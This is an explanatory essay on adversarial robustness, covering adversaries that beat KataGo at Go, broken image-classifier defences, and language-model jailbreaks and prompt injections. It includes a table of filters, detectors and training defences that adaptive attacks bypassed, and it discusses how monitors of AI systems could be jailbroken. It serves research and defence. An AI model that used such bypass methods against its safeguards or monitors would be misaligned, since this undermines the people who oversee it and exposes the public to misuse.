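| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
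| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

All the search levels for KataGo are well above the 64 visits that Tseng and colleagues say the December 2023 network needs to be superhuman. The defences still had some effect. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo 97% of the time. More search also reduced the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network, to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

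In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu suggested that the network had learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so more search corrects it more easily than it corrects misjudged rings.

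Training the adversaries took much less compute than training their opponents. The gift adversary used 6% as much compute as its opponent, the last round's adversary 26%, and the separately trained one under 5%. These percentages overstate the attackers' advantage, because the opponents' totals include all the compute that made KataGo strong at Go. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

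The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. The new program was weaker than KataGo, but with 32,768 visits it reached roughly the level of top human players and beat professionals in two games out of three. It had learned entirely from its own games, and it still misjudged rings. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, though it may contribute. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng et al., 2024) reports that a network combining both designs is more robust than a similar convolutional one but still vulnerable. The other part of Wu's explanation, that self-play produces too few rings to learn from, fits all these results.

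### What the defences lacked

Tseng and colleagues attribute the failures to two gaps. One is that defences did not generalise efficiently. After training against one kind of ring, KataGo still lost to rings of a different size or with a different arrangement of stones inside. People find these differences minor, but the network seems to need more examples for each. Wu points out that the variations multiply quickly, because the ring can be large or small, the group inside can be safe or in danger, and either side may be a few moves ahead in the race to capture the other.

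The other gap is a lack of diversity in training. In self-play, a program only faces an opponent that plays the way it does and has the same weaknesses. Training against an adversary adds little variety, because the adversary isn't rewarded for finding new exploits once one works. Nine rounds therefore exposed KataGo to only a handful of attacks, and each took so much compute to find that collecting many more was impractical.

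Several remedies might close these gaps. More efficient ways of finding attacks would allow training on many more of them. Other methods train a population of different players, or aim directly for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, as a program for the board game Stratego did. A defender could also keep learning while an attacker probes it. None of these approaches had produced a robust Go program by the time Tseng and colleagues wrote their paper.

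KataGo has since released its own transformer network. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the network misreads complicated fights less often. That is an improvement in ordinary play, and the earlier transformer program shows why it cannot replace a test against a newly trained adversary.

### Objections to the Go result

The contest may seem unfair, since the adversary practised for the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single processor while KataGo could not learn. One commenter compared it to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times and then claiming to have beaten him. The objection has some force, because KataGo had been public since 2019 and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had used these exploits before their algorithm found them. But Pelrine learned the strategy from game records alone,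 and it also worked on programs that the adversary had never queried. An attacker could therefore develop an exploit against an open system and use it on a closed one. Like KataGo in this contest, deployed models commonly have fixed weights. A system trained to satisfy a reward model also practises against that model in much the same way as the adversary practised against KataGo.

Letting the defender learn does help. In the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary over 95% of the time with 256 visits. This gives some support to Greenblatt's argument that a reward model only has to withstand the system currently training against it. However, KataGo could learn from its defeats because the rules of Go determine who has won, and human raters may not recognise a bad answer as reliably.

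Another objection is that rings of this kind hardly ever occur in normal games. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". For most users, the average is what matters. But rarity doesn't protect a program when an opponent can steer the game towards the rare position. It also doesn't fully explain the failure, because human players rarely see such rings either, and a novice can learn to defend against them from a short explanation.

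Patches work against known attacks and make new ones harder to find. Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training might make KataGo impractical to exploit. KataGo's developers used only a few tenths of a percent of its training games for this, because they also wanted to preserve its strength in ordinary play. The failures so far are evidence that robustness takes a large, deliberate effort, not that it is impossible.

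It is harder to say how much Go reveals about other systems, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the idea that superhuman ability always brings robustness. Timbers and colleagues also independently trained an attacker that won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero, another self-play system, with 800 visits. But neither result shows how often such failures occur elsewhere, or how much harm they would do. Losing a game of Go is harmless, and the same kind of error would be dangerous only in a system that controls something important.

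Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive and an author of both Go papers, told Scientific American that if researchers cannot fix the problem in a domain as simple as Go, they have little prospect of soon fixing similar flaws in chatbots. This is plausible because chatbots accept a far wider range of inputs. But Go programs are harder to defend in other ways. KataGo learns almost entirely from its own games, while a language model learns from a vast range of human writing, which may cover more unusual cases. A Go program also has to keep playing, whereas a chatbot can refuse a suspicious request.

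## Carlini's record of broken defences, and language-model jailbreaks

Most published defences for image classifiers failed once someone attacked them competently, which is a discouraging precedent for chatbots. The attacker was often Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who left Google DeepMind in March 2025 for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He is pessimistic about robustness largely because he has broken so many defences, some of them with little effort.

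### Thirteen defences from leading conferences

In 2017 almost nobody who proposed a defence tested it with an adaptive attack. A third did so in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen newer defences that leading machine-learning conferences had accepted. They chose defences based on different ideas and broke every one. Under attack, most of the defended networks did no better than a baseline without the defence. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences replied, and all twelve agreed that the attacks worked.

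The original tests had overstated robustness for several reasons. Some researchers reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence and did not change it to suit their own. Others gave the attack the wrong loss function to maximise. If the network still classifies the input with the highest loss correctly, even a perfect search will fail.

Many of the defences also masked their gradients, and k-Winners-Take-All was designed to do so. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can alter which values are kept and make the network's scores jump. Some defences that combined a new idea with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because their inventors had trained against an attack too weak to find the network's mistakes.

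Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. They did not choose the thirteen defences at random, so we can't infer a failure rate for the whole field from their result, and they acknowledge that some of the ideas may still have merit. They also did not break standard adversarial training, which the CIFAR-10 record depends on.

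Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably", but he found defences failing in the same ways as two years earlier. These included some whose inventors had argued at length that they were not hiding gradients. He partly blamed how conferences work. Each one received between fifty and a hundred papers on defences, too many for the few reviewers who could check them. Inventors who break their own defence after six months of work also have nothing to publish. The thirteen failures are therefore partly evidence about academic incentives, and the field might have looked less hopeless if those incentives had been better.

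### Carlini's case for pessimism

In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compares robustness with image generation. His slides go from the synthetic images of 2014 to a photorealistic 2022 image of a corgi in sunglasses cycling through Times Square. He then compares flaws in the robustness of neural networks from 2013 to 2022 in the same way, with a sad face as his only comment.

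Carlini argues that difficulty alone cannot explain the lack of progress, because other security problems are difficult too. Cryptographers took less than six years to develop AES, a standard cipher that he calls "basically perfect". After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, undergraduates were still breaking published defences. The comparison is a little unfair, because cipher designers can choose whatever function is hardest to break, while a classifier has to reproduce human judgements about pictures, and nobody can write those judgements down exactly.

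Carlini's answer to whether the field had made zero progress was "Obviously not". He said researchers had become good at evaluating defences, at least when they tried hard. He was most surprised by the result for certified robustness on ImageNet, which he jokingly described as a contest between six years of researchers training robust networks and "one diffusion model", a type of image generator. If a general-purpose image generator can help that much, progress in capability does sometimes improve robustness.

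Carlini was gloomier by 2024, when he spoke to alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said that the CIFAR-10 record had once seemed on course for about 90% but had reached a plateau, after more than 9,000 papers in ten years. The record was in fact still rising slowly, but it was far below 90%. He also demonstrated an attack on a defence from a top security conference. The inventors' own attack had raised the network's accuracy from 92% to about 100%, which meant the attack was faulty. Carlini changed one character in the test code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

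Adam Gleave asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might, because a thousand-word prompt gives an attacker far fewer dimensions than a picture does. But he worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence worked. He could check a defence for image classifiers in two days, but he knew of no one who could do the same for a language model.

### Why progress on language models is hard to measure

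Carlini also co-wrote the fullest version of this argument, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026), with Rando, Zhang and others. They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their main example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to give help it was trained to refuse.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the pixels stay within the limit, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. People have trouble judging harm too, since a non-expert cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Jailbreaks also have no natural counterpart to the 8/255 limit. An image of a cat that has been changed into a dog is no longer a fair test of a cat classifier, but a model should refuse to explain bomb-making whatever the prompt looks like, so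 every possible prompt counts as a permitted attack. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model.

These problems are harder to solve in language models because text is made of discrete units. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly in a useful direction but cannot change a word slightly, so gradients help much less. People still find better attacks than programs do. This makes defence harder, because adversarial training depends on a program that can produce millions of strong attacks. Without one, developers train on known attacks or add filters, and cannot prove anything about the result.

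Most researchers use another language model to judge whether an answer was harmful. These judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless, and attackers can fool them too. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers and the defence will get a near-perfect score. Companies also change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat an earlier test on the same system.

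Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, independently reached similar conclusions and pointed out that a useful check on robustness tests has been lost with language models. An attacker who can change a picture without limit can always fool an image classifier by replacing the picture, so a test that reports otherwise is broken. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the input and no defences on the model, so a low success rate may only mean that the attack was poor.

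Rando and colleagues consider the objection that jailbreaks ought to be easier to stop than adversarial examples, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not label inputs correctly. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They concede that newer models may well be harder to attack than older ones, citing work by OpenAI from 2023 and 2025, but say that the improvement is in average cases and that worst-case security has "barely improved". This position is much milder than their subtitle. Most of the paper shows that progress is hard to measure, which is as much a reason to doubt claims of no progress as claims of success.

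### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model will read, such as an email, to turn it against its user. For most of the twelve, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

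| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markings to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens the text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
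| Runs a hidden check for tampering | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

In ordinary tests, by contrast, a fixed set of known attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and only training that kept generating new attacks gave real protection.

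They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if at least one person succeeded.

The experiment shows that the original evaluations provided no evidence of worst-case robustness. It provides much less evidence of how hard the attacks were, because Nasr and colleagues used ample computing power and deliberately did not study the resources the attacks required. They tested each defence mainly on its own, whereas a commercial service combines several with human monitoring. The twelve defences also did not include Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to screen conversations in real time. The team considers even the detectors that failed somewhat useful because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

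### What a jailbreak costs

The most encouraging evidence comes from measuring how long attacks take. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute pose as attackers and record how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, the earlier system took 10 minutes to break with a method that was already public. The later one took more than 7 hours, about forty times as long, and required a new method.

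This supports Hendrycks's view that robustness is more achievable for language models than for vision, but the comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems, and the same model was often much easier to break on other subjects. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, including one that took an expert 7 hours to break. The answers these jailbreaks produced were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

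The institute also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and found almost no relation (R² = 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). The institute says the strength of the safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them. The comparison does not control for that work, so it cannot rule out some benefit from capability, but it fits the claim that robustness does not arise as a by-product of greater capability.

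Developers still differ greatly in how well they protect their models. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what it would cost to reliably get help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. At the same time, FAR.AI published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so the developers of the weaker models could evidently have protected them better without a scientific breakthrough.

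Jailbreaks can also become easier to find. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can do the searching, the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak are no longer a reliable measure of a system's protection.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Testers, including the British institute, had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak that got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US government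 imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the jailbreak did little harm because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Access returned on 1 July, an outcome Bove (2026) called "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The software developer Simon Willison noted at the time that Carlini was reportedly among the Anthropic staff who met the Commerce Department during the dispute.

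Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but it also admits that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The company aims instead to make them hard to develop, narrow and short-lived. Its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. It has also proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. These scores are irrelevant under the worst-case standard, which counts any successful attack as a failure.

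### When higher costs protect people

Both sides can be right because they are judging different things. Nasr and colleagues ask whether a successful attack exists. A company running a service can also ask whether anyone will find it before the company notices. It can ban users who keep trying and fix a vulnerability once someone reports it.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt gets the account banned with probability b. The chance that an account succeeds before it is banned is

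$$P = \frac{p}{p + b(1-p)}$$

Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success (p). If nobody is ever banned, the chance that a patient attacker eventually succeeds with one account (P) is 100%. If half of failed attempts lead to a ban, P drops to about 2%. The model's worst-case robustness is zero in both cases, but in the second an attacker needs about fifty accounts for each success.

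By the same formula, though, an attacker who can open 100 accounts has about an 86% chance of succeeding with at least one. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts, which raises p, and may practise on another model where nobody is monitoring them. An occasional success is tolerable if the result is spam or a rude answer, and making attacks take fifty times as much effort will deter most people. If one success could help someone cause a pandemic, the effort required has to deter even the richest and most patient attacker in the world.

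Models with downloadable weights lack most of these advantages. The developer has no accounts to ban and cannot repair copies that people already have. According to the UK AI Security Institute's trends report, users can also cheaply remove a model's training to refuse and switch off any filters. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may help, but when the institute tested this on protein models in October 2026, it found the protection might not survive further training. In July it had estimated that the best downloadable models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at cyber tasks. Strong safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay misuse by months, which is useful if people spend the time fixing vulnerable software.

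Monitors for other AI systems are a harder case. Even if a suspect system gets only a few attempts, as Shlegeris expects, the time a human expert needs to find a jailbreak is a poor guide to how long a more capable AI system would take.
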